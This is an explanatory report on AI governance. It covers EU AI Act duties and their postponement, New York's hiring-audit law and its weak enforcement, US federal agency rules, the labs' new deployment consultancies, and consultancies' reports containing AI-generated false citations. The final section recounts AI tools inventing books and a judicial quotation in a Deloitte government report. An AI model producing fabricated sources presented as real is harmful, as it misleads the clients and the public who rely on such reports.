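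Article 17 requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a *quality management system*. The company must have written policies, procedures and instructions that cover how it designs, tests and corrects its product, and who is responsible for what. Small developers may do this on a smaller scale, provided their systems still comply.

European standards bodies have drafted a standard, prEN 18286, that turns Article 17 into specific controls a company can put in place and audit. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that developers who follow the final version will have a *presumption of conformity* once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Authorities will assume that these developers meet the requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give developers this presumption.

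### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's main duties, which the Omnibus left unchanged. The deployer must use the system according to the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Organisations seem to leave out authority most often, as the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study found.

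The deployer must also monitor the system, again based on the developer's instructions. Article 26 sets no sample size or alarm threshold. If the instructions recommend only a "regular review", a company that checks ten results a month could argue that it complies, although it would take a long time to notice that the error rate had tripled.

If the deployer has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months.

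Article 26 does not explicitly require local validation. Its closest requirement is that deployers ensure any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A European hospital could apparently install a model like Epic's, follow the instructions and satisfy Article 26 without first testing the model on its own patients. Other laws on medical devices may require more, but the AI Act omits local validation, which would have been the most informative check on Michigan's sepsis alerts.

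Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the organisation will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authority and update the assessment if any of these details change.

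To reduce paperwork, the Omnibus lets organisations reuse parts of the impact assessment they may already have written under data protection law. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum and that national authorities may demand closer scrutiny. The developer's duties, by contrast, are the same throughout the EU.

### Monitoring and reporting by the developer

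Under Article 72, the developer must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The European Commission's *Article 72* page mentions deployers as one source of these data, and Article 26 requires deployers to pass on relevant information. This should ease the poor visibility between developers and deployers that NIST's workshop participants described. The duty is loosely worded, so developers and deployers will still need contracts that specify what data they share and how often.

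Under Article 73, the developer must report *serious incidents* to the authority in the country where they happened. The Act defines these as faults that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists three deadlines for reporting.

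| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These deadlines are maximums, and they run from when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The developer must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first, which is what OpenAI told the Australian inquiry it should have done.

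After reporting, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could obscure the cause. A developer that wants to release a fix the same day should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

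### An employer that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain in Italy buys software from an Irish company to score job applicants. Hiring is on the Annex III list, so once the high-risk rules apply, the two companies will have the following duties.

| Stage | Developer | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Run a quality management system; document and assess the software; declare that it complies; register it; write instructions and a monitoring plan | Appoint trained overseers with authority; tell staff and their representatives if the software will also assess them; complete a data protection assessment where the law requires one |
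| During use | Collect and analyse performance data; keep the logs it controls; correct faults | Follow the instructions; monitor results; check input data; keep logs; tell applicants about the software |
| After a serious fault | Report it, investigate and correct it | Suspend use where there is a risk; tell the developer at once, then the authorities; cooperate with them |

The Irish company assesses its own software, because only the biometric systems on the Annex III list may need an outside assessor. The chain is a private business with no public role, so it doesn't have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment. A public hospital using the same software to hire nurses would have to.

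Some months after launch, the developer updates the software. It then recommends interviewing 300 of the next 1,000 men who apply and 180 of the next 1,000 women. The manager who oversees the software finds that it now marks people down for gaps in employment, which many of the women have because they took time off to raise children.

The manager might not have found this by following the instructions alone, because Article 26 does not require the chain to compare men with women. The Omnibus makes such checks easier to do lawfully by allowing deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. But the provision states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

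The chain now has reason to think that the software puts applicants' rights at risk, so it must stop using the software and notify the developer and the Italian authority. If the pattern breaches EU equality law, it is also a serious incident. Lawyers could argue for months about whether it does, since a gap in employment may be relevant to some jobs. It is safer to report early and say what remains uncertain. If the developer has sold the same version to employers in several countries, the fault may count as a widespread infringement, which would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

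Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires the chain to reconsider the women it turned down. If the software had recommended women at the same rate as men, it would have recommended another 120. The rejected women would probably have to rely on equality law, and on the chain still having the logs when they complain.

Employers can also take on the developer's duties by accident. Suppose the chain's recruiters paste applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank them, instead of using the specialist software. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. On a plain reading, the chain would then have every duty in the developer's column. The chatbot's maker does not have to help the chain meet those duties if it has clearly stated that customers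 must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Companies that do not know which tools their staff use could be in this position without realising it.

### The new timetable

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; AI literacy |
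| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses on the Annex III list (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is outside the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page still gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is hard to see which incidents a developer would have to report before then.

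The case for the delay is that neither the authorities nor the standards were ready. EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that the Commission had listed final contact points for only five of the 27 countries, with three more awaiting national approval. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk in May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline. Its final guidance on serious incidents was about a year overdue.

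The European Parliament and Council argue that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. A developer might have built a quality management system in 2026 and then rebuilt it when the standard was published. Few companies report a policy on human oversight, so many deployers were probably not ready either.

The argument for delay is weaker for some of the deployer's duties. An employer does not need a European standard to tell applicants that software is scoring them, to keep logs for six months or to name someone who can switch the software off. The EU could have kept these duties on the original date and postponed the rest. Instead, applicants will wait another 16 months for a notice that costs employers very little. Monitoring would have been harder to keep on that date, because the deployer has to follow instructions that the developer may not have written yet.

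The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. If a developer lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules will apply to that system only if its design later changes significantly. The developer can keep selling the same model to new customers. Some developers may put off improvements to avoid losing the exemption, and old versions can stay in use for years, as Epic's original sepsis model did. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, whatever their age.

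The extra time may not be enough for everyone to be ready. The Commission's template for monitoring plans is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before developers of hiring software will need a plan. Unless the EU passes another postponement, the duties will start on the new dates even if the standards are late again.

### What happened when New York City regulated hiring software

Few respondents in BCG's survey saw regulators as the main force holding them to account. Whether legal duties change what employers do depends partly on how officials enforce them. New York City has tried a narrower law on the same kind of software.

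New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The Italian chain's software selects 18% of women and 30% of men, so the ratio for women is 0.6. American employers and regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

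For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices (about 3%).

These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law, however bad they look. Some employers may not use such tools. Others may use one but give its score no more weight than other criteria, which can put it outside the city's definition. Employers judge this themselves and don't have to publish their conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this *null compliance*.

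Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them. An investigator would need the employers' internal records to tell which explanation is right.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city department that enforces the law, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two. When auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the gap suggests the department was missing many possible violations.

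Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. If the employer has not published a notice, they have little basis for a complaint. The EU law has the same weakness, and many countries have not yet named the authority that would receive complaints.

In other respects the EU law should be harder to avoid. A developer that claims an exemption for a system on the Annex III list must register it, so officials can at least find the claim and ask for the reasoning. Authorities can demand documents from both companies. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with $500 to $1,500 per violation in New York. New York's experience is good evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when employers decide for themselves whether it applies and officials wait for complaints, but it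 is much weaker evidence about a law with active inspectors. The EU will not have its own evidence on hiring software until at least 2028.

### The US government's rules for its own agencies

The US federal government has imposed comparable duties on its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work.

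These rules go further than the EU's by requiring agencies to test a system before they use it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results. This comes close to a duty of local validation. But the rules bind only federal agencies, and a later administration can withdraw a memorandum far more easily than the EU can repeal a law.

Outsiders can follow compliance in 2026 mainly through what agencies publish, especially their yearly inventories of AI uses. An inventory can show that an agency has not completed a required assessment, but judging the quality of a completed one would require an inspector general or another auditor with access to the system. Similarly, it took the comptroller's staff to find the cases that New York's own reviewers had missed.

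## The labs' deployment companies: what the demand for outside help is for

Both the EU AI Act and the US government's rules expect organisations to have competent people overseeing their most consequential AI systems, but many organisations lack such people. In May 2026 two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each launched a company that sends engineers to work inside client organisations. The engineers' main task is to get AI into daily use. Clients may also want help controlling it, but that is a different service, and both developers have said much less about it.

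### How the labs moved into consulting

OpenAI first worked through established consultancies, forming the Frontier Alliance with BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini in February 2026. Their consultants work with OpenAI's engineers to put AI agents into clients' software development, sales and customer support. Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, said in Reuters' *OpenAI Pushes Forward-Deployed AI Engineers in Tieups with Consulting Giants* (2026) that OpenAI did not want to end up doing the work itself: "We want our customers to become self-sufficient."

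On 4 May, Anthropic announced a venture for mid-sized companies with three investment firms, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (Anthropic, 2026) gives community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of organisations that lack the staff to build and run advanced AI systems. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. Also in May, the venture bought an AI services firm, Fractional AI. In July it took the name Ode with Anthropic and put Fractional's two founders in charge, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). In August it bought another firm, Casper Studios (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*).

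OpenAI followed on 11 May with the OpenAI Deployment Company. OpenAI (2026) said the new company would start with more than $4 billion, 19 partner firms, and about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from Tomoro, a consultancy OpenAI had agreed to buy. According to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*, the company agreed in July to buy a second firm, Northslope, for an undisclosed price, and the purchase would give it hundreds of engineers.

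Both companies rely on *forward deployed engineers*, who work inside a client's organisation to build and install AI systems. Palantir, a data-analysis company, pioneered the role, and until 2016 it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* Orosz describes the job as a mix of software, sales and platform engineering. Clients who have worked beside an engineer for months can easily forget that the job includes sales.

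| | Ode with Anthropic | OpenAI Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 May 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Initial capital | About $1.5 billion | More than $4 billion |
| Control | Standalone company | OpenAI has majority ownership |
| Engineers | About 160 in August | Hundreds, once it owns Northslope |
| Early clients | Mid-sized companies, including some that its investors own | Companies with a long relationship with OpenAI |
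| Models | Anthropic's Claude first, rivals' where Claude can't do the job | OpenAI's |

The figure for Ode's engineers comes from Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*. Its choice of models comes from Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. Other technology companies are doing the same thing. Amazon's cloud business is putting $1 billion into an organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*

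### From diagnosis to launch

In the typical engagement OpenAI described when it launched the company, engineers first diagnose where AI could create the most value. The client's leaders and operating teams then help select a few workflows, such as handling an insurance claim from first call to payment. Working inside the organisation, the engineers design, build, test and deploy a system for each workflow, connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools, controls and business processes. Each team has one to five engineers and stays for months or years, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Chinese by Zhao, in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*.

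Anthropic's example is a group of doctors' practices whose clinicians spend hours a day on notes, billing codes and requests for treatment approval. Engineers would sit down with the clinicians and IT staff to build tools that fit how they already work. That should avoid some of the failures researchers saw when practitioners downloaded a toolkit and ran it on their own.

Both developers say little about governance. OpenAI mentions a client's controls only as something its models would connect to, and governance only as something that matters in Tomoro's work for companies such as Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say whether anyone except the builders would test a system, who would monitor it after launch, or who could switch it off. Anthropic promises long-term support and adds, in a joint press release with its investors (Anthropic, 2026), that the venture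 will "design, build, and maintain" AI systems, but it does not explain what maintenance includes.

Launch announcements are advertisements, and the contracts may well cover all of this. OpenAI's Frontier platform also includes a system for observing agents at work. But both developers advertise that their systems will improve as new models come out. Clients would have to repeat their local validation each time, which someone would have to pay for.

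The most specific result so far comes from BBVA, a Spanish bank. Its staff had spent months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer then proposed a new design, in which some agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao. BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in reporting a success, but the improvement is large enough to be worth having even if the bank rounded the figures in its favour.

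A tool that is 80% accurate still gets one case in five wrong, so its value depends on how many of those errors its users catch. If a tool analyses 1,000 credit files at 60% accuracy, it makes 400 errors, and wary analysts who catch 95% of them let 20 through. At 80% accuracy it makes only 200 errors, but if the analysts have started to trust the tool and catch only 85%, they let 30 through. The agents that check other agents may help, but the same engineer introduced them, and they may miss the same errors as the agents they check. The bank would have to measure the errors left after human review to know whether its credit decisions have improved.

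Parekh reports that Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, expects a new home-security business built with Ode's engineers to earn $500 million a year by 2030, compared with an earlier ceiling of $160 million. The products recognise familiar faces and learn a household's routines, so Chamberlain will have to decide what happens when a camera mistakes a stranger for a relative.

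LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, paid Ode a few million dollars for an agent that cut the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. This comes from *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an article on Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents, so the details deserve some caution. LogicGate owns the agent and is selling it to other companies. This makes LogicGate the developer for those customers and responsible for testing and correcting the agent, although another firm's engineers helped to build it.

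Both ventures are still young. In July the Deployment Company was choosing its first clients. By November Ode had several dozen clients, according to Le Fil IA. The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that the labs and their investors were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers.

### Help to build and help to govern

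The rush to hire engineers shows that companies want help getting AI to work. Monthly job listings for forward deployed engineers grew by more than 800% between January and September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Send Engineers to Rescue Enterprise Pilots*. The role was rare before, so the percentage is better evidence that demand grew than of how large it is. It also doesn't show how many companies want help with governance, because a company may badly want someone to connect a model to its billing system but have no interest in measuring how often the model is wrong.

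The best figures on governance come from the IAPP, a professional body for people who work in privacy and AI governance. In spring 2024 it surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, and 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance. The share was close to 90% among organisations already using AI. These figures probably overstate how common such work was among organisations in general, since people who answer an IAPP survey tend to work in the field. The survey is also more than two years old. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella) lists what respondents found difficult. The last column of the table below is a judgement about how much an outside firm could do, and does not come from the survey.

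| Difficulty in delivering AI governance | Respondents | What an outside firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of understanding of AI | 49% | Train staff |
| Lack of understanding of compliance duties | 49% | Train staff and explain the rules |
| Expectations for AI unclear or not followed up | 39% | Draft them, but leaders must enforce them |
| Too few resources for the governance work required | 37% | Supply people, for a fee |
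| No voice for AI governance at senior levels | 35% | Very little |
| Shortage of qualified AI professionals | 31% | Supply them |
| Competing priorities | 31% | Very little |

(Elsewhere the report gives the share that had trouble finding qualified professionals as 23.5%, without explaining the difference.) An outsider can help with the two most common difficulties, so the demand for advice is real. But about a third of respondents named a lack of senior representation, and a similar share named competing priorities, which no consultant can settle for the client. Only 10% blamed a lack of support from the board. Yet 44% said, when asked about reporting on AI governance, that there was no clear mandate for it. Many boards seem to approve of the work without deciding who should do it.

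The demand may be changing as programmes get older. At its 2026 conference the IAPP held a session called *AI Governance Year 2*, about what to do once the policies and the inventory exist. The programme listed periodic reviews of high-risk systems, frequent changes to those systems, and the limits of monitoring by an organisation's own staff alone. Trustible, which sells governance software, sponsored the session, and one of the speakers came from Grant Thornton, but the topics match the weaknesses in the company surveys. The IAPP has also begun to publish salaries for AI governance work, in Kanthasamy and Jones's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. This suggests that employers now treat the work as an occupation rather than just an extra duty for the privacy team.

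Vendors' figures on governance staff call for more caution. Vanta, which sells compliance software, reports one governance position for every seven jobs building AI in *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026). Nobody has established what the ratio should be, and one reviewer may be enough for seven engineers working on the same low-risk product. The IAPP also found that many employers move their own privacy officers and lawyers into governance, and job advertisements miss these moves.

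KPMG, which advises companies on AI, found that 64% of UK firms hold top executives or above accountable for AI decisions, compared with 54% elsewhere (Kelly, 2026, *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*). Only 39% of UK firms have a single named executive, while another 25% leave accountability to the chief executive or an executive committee. That may work well for strategy, but a committee is hard to reach when an assistant starts giving customers wrong deadlines outside working hours.

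### What an organisation can buy

The home insurer could save a lot of work by hiring one of these firms to build its claims assistant. The firm's experienced engineers would connect the model to the policy documents and set the access limits. The insurer could buy monitoring software from one supplier and staff training from another. It could also pay for *AI assurance*, the testing, auditing or certification of an AI system or the organisation behind it, often by an outside party.

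| What the insurer can buy | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Engineers to build the assistant | A decision on what the assistant may tell customers |
| Monitoring software | Someone who answers the alarm and may act on it |
| An independent test | Claims handlers who can say which errors matter |
| An audit or certificate | The will and the money to correct what the auditor finds |
| Training courses | Time for staff to use what they learned |

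The insurer keeps ownership even if outsiders do all the technical work, because the customers' contracts are with the insurer. In Europe, a deployer of a high-risk system can hire a firm to help with its duties but remains the deployer.

The authority to stop a system is a little more flexible. The insurer could let a contractor switch the assistant off at night, much as a shop lets a security firm call the police. It would have to agree in advance which problems justify this, accept some false alarms, and not complain about the lost savings the next morning, because a contractor who expects to lose the account for switching the system off is unlikely to do it.

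Outsiders can acquire some knowledge of the client's own work. An engineer who spends six months with claims handlers will learn that the policies from the old company have unusual wording, but may become the only person who knows how the assistant handles them. Dresser is right to want self-sufficient customers, and the insurer can test whether it has become one. Before the engineers leave, its own staff should change a policy document, rerun the tests, switch the assistant off and restore it, while the engineers watch without helping. If a step fails, the engineers still have to teach it.

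Consultancies argue that they are better than the labs at this organisational side. Arun Chandrasekaran of the advisory firm Gartner told the Journal that AI labs have the technical strength but lack direct access to boards and top executives, and can't discuss in depth how to transform a business. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy, and it has put $150 million into a network of partners that includes BCG, Bain and Accenture. BCG's Vikas Taneja said that consultants' main strength is helping companies with wider problems such as managing change. But managing change usually means getting staff to adopt a system, and does not necessarily include giving them the power to reject it.

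### Whose interests the advice serves

McKinsey sells advice to the kind of companies it surveys. It has also invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company, as have Capgemini and the consultancy Bain & Company. When a client asks McKinsey whether to deploy AI, or which developer to use, McKinsey may profit from recommending OpenAI.

This gives little reason to distrust McKinsey's 2026 survey of AI trust. McKinsey finished collecting answers in January, before it joined OpenAI's alliance in February and appeared among the investors in May. The finding that governance lags behind technology also does not obviously help sell OpenAI's models. The investment matters more for McKinsey's future surveys and for its advice to individual clients, who can ask it to disclose the stake and explain which alternatives it considered.

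The labs' own engineers have a more obvious interest in selling their lab's model. They are unlikely to tell the insurer that a clearer claims form would help customers more than an assistant, or that a competitor's model makes fewer mistakes on the insurer's policies. Ode's willingness to use rival models where Claude can't do the job is some reassurance, although Ode itself judges whether Claude can. A client can at least diagnose the problem itself, or pay someone else to, before hiring a lab's engineers to build the solution.

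How a client pays also affects the advice. Le Fil IA reports that most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee and fewer than 10% pay bonuses for results, though Ode wants more of them to. With a bonus, the client pays less if the work fails, but a poorly chosen result can give the firm a reason to advise against pausing a faulty system. Suppose the insurer's assistant saves $200,000 a month in call-centre costs and the engineers' firm receives 10% of the savings. If the insurer suspends the assistant for three months to correct wrong deadlines, the firm loses $60,000, whereas under a fixed fee it would lose nothing. The insurer could reduce this problem by also tying the bonus to the error rate and having its own claims handlers grade the answers.

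According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's company expects to earn money from services, shares in product revenue and jointly owned products. The last two give it a reason to keep a system running. PYMNTS also reports that OpenAI guaranteed its investors a return of at least 17.5% a year for five years. If outside investors put in the full $4 billion, they would be due between $7.5 billion and $9 billion after five years, including their original money, depending on whether the return compounds. That puts considerable pressure on OpenAI to sell quickly. Anthropic's investors hold ordinary shares with no guaranteed return, so their returns depend more directly on how well Ode does.

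Investors in the deployment companies often also own the clients. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners have more than 2,000 businesses in their portfolios, and Anthropic expects its investors' companies to be among Ode's first customers. A finance director whose company belongs to one of these investors may find it awkward to turn down the deployment company's engineers, and Lichtenberg notes that such directors already face pressure from owners to adopt AI. Some of the apparent demand for the deployment companies therefore comes from their own shareholders. But an owner loses money if a bad system damages one of its businesses, so it has more reason than an ordinary supplier to care how the system performs after launch.

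Clients also give the engineers access to their data. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warns that the labs are absorbing customers' data and will eventually compete with those customers. Palantir sells a rival service, so the warning is good for its business. But what data a lab may keep affects safety as well as trade secrets. Parekh reports that Anthropic requires business customers of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it can detect attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI is developing a system that it says will detect misuse without keeping the data. Clients who want a developer to monitor for attacks will have to decide how much of their data it may see.

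### Why a client might hire them anyway

The labs' best argument is that skills are scarce. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, calls the shortage of people who can install AI one of the most significant bottlenecks to its adoption. Independent hospitals test their models far less than hospitals in large systems do, and community banks are probably in a similar position. If such organisations are going to use AI anyway, a system built by experienced engineers is likely to be safer than one built by an overstretched IT department. BBVA's own team had worked on its tool for months without reaching 60%.

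Close access to the developer is another advantage. Anthropic says that Claude's abilities change every month or even every week, and that Ode's engineers will work closely with its research and product teams. An engineer in that position might have warned a client about a change like the GPT-4o update before it arrived, and could report the client's problems to people able to correct the model. Having engineers spend time with both sides is also a promising way to help developers and deployers, who see too little of each other's work.

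The same closeness makes these engineers a poor choice to run the final test. They chose the design, their employer sells the model, and they would have to report their own mistakes. A client could sensibly hire the lab's company to build the system and a firm with no stake in the system to test it, then have its own staff decide whether to launch. If a small client would struggle to pay the second fee, its staff could write the test questions and mark the answers, and the outside firm could check only the method and a sample of the marks.

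### If organisations set the pace

The size of the labs' investment fits an argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly models improve. Kapoor and colleagues expect models to keep improving quickly, but even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years. They want researchers to ask which obstacles institutions could safely reduce, and have founded a non-profit to study them.

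OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to raise more than $5 billion for engineers suggests that better models alone are not enough to change how companies work. This evidence is only moderately strong, because the labs also want revenue and long relationships with large customers. Future models may also do much of the work of connecting themselves to a client's systems, which would end the shortage of engineers without help from consultants.

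Either way, more engineers would speed up only some of the work. Suppose the insurer used to build three assistants a year, and its one experienced reviewer had four months to validate each. With outside engineers, it can build twelve. The reviewer now has a month for each, so the insurer must hire more reviewers, launch fewer assistants or accept weaker tests. The reviewer can save some time by reusing questions from one assistant to the next, and by spending far less time on a tool that drafts internal memos than on one that quotes deadlines to customers. But it still takes months to find out whether older customers have stopped making claims, however many engineers the insurer hires.

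## Consultancies' withdrawn reports: advisers who did not check their own use of AI

Consultancies advise organisations on using AI responsibly, and they also use it to prepare their own reports. Since August 2025, outsiders have found false references in reports by each of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The best-documented case is Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system, because two government departments later released their correspondence about it.

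### The Australian report

In December 2024, the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The employment department wanted independent assurance that the system was working as intended. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* puts the contract at about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report of July 2025 described defects in the system and difficulty tracing its rules back to the law.

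Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the report's sources did not exist, according to Fortune (2025). Deloitte had cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, one of them on five different pages. It had also invented a quotation from a Federal Court judge. On 22 August a journalist asked the employment department about the false references, and the department gave Deloitte until the end of the day to respond.

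Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter of 2 September, released in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. The employment department had approved Deloitte's use of generative AI to analyse the welfare system's code, after considering a proposal that set out the risks. The errors came from a separate use of AI just before the report was issued, when the team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations.

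Deloitte had trained the team to check AI output against the sources. The firm wrote that a review had corrected some errors but missed others, and did not say who did the review or what it involved. The team had given the AI tools a complete list of its sources. If that list was accurate, anyone could have spotted the invented books by comparing the finished footnotes with it.

### What Deloitte told its client

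Deloitte also claimed in that letter to have told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations the nature and cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this in a letter of 8 September, which the department included in its *Documents released under FOI*. She wrote that Deloitte staff had apologised immediately but described the errors as poorly transcribed citations, and had never told the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte had by then acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI. Rishniw asked it to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

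On 26 September Deloitte supplied a corrected report, which disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an Australian Financial Review story, the stated purpose was to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps". This was the code-analysis tool that the department had approved. The changes Deloitte listed in its covering letter did not include disclosing the tools that had produced the false citations, so readers of the corrected report would naturally have blamed the approved tool for them.

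### Whether the findings survive

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is probably true for much of the technical work. An inaccurate footnote about administrative law does not change whether the code has a defect, and the department can confirm a defect by examining the system.

The legal and policy arguments depend more on their sources. Deloitte cited an article by the academic Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify a recommendation about how to structure the system. According to the journalist's enquiry, the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare, so correcting the title would not make it support the recommendation. If a source does not exist, the recommendation either never depended on it or has lost some of its support. Readers needed to know which was true of each recommendation, but Deloitte gave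 only a general assurance.

False footnotes also affect how far readers can trust the rest of an assurance report. Most readers can't repeat the interviews and tests behind it, but they can look up its references, which are some of their best evidence of how carefully the firm worked. Deloitte's explanation limits the damage, because a tool used for final formatting could not have corrupted the earlier code analysis. However, Deloitte produced both the explanation and the "independent" review of the report, which its own chief risk officer directed. That review apparently missed something too, since the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records that a further corrected version replaced the September one in February 2026.

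Readers can therefore still use the findings that the department can reproduce from its own system. Someone needs to trace each claim in the legal reasoning to a real source before readers use it.

### Three more reports

Deloitte's Canadian firm had made the same mistake two months before the Australian report came out. In May 2025 Newfoundland and Labrador published the firm's plan for staffing its health service, a report that cost nearly C$1.6 million. In November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that at least four of the cited papers did not appear to exist. One was cited for the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting new ones. Martha MacLeod, whom Deloitte had named as a co-author of that paper, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it.

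Deloitte said that AI was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" and stood by its recommendations (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). The health department told Brake (2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*) that the plan's long-term value lay in its forecasting model, and that the false citations did not affect the model. Even if so, a model that forecasts staff numbers can't replace the missing evidence on whether retention payments save money.

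The EY and KPMG reports were publicity rather than work for a client. GPTZero, which found the faults in both, sells software that detects AI-written text and false citations, so it benefits when such cases attract attention.

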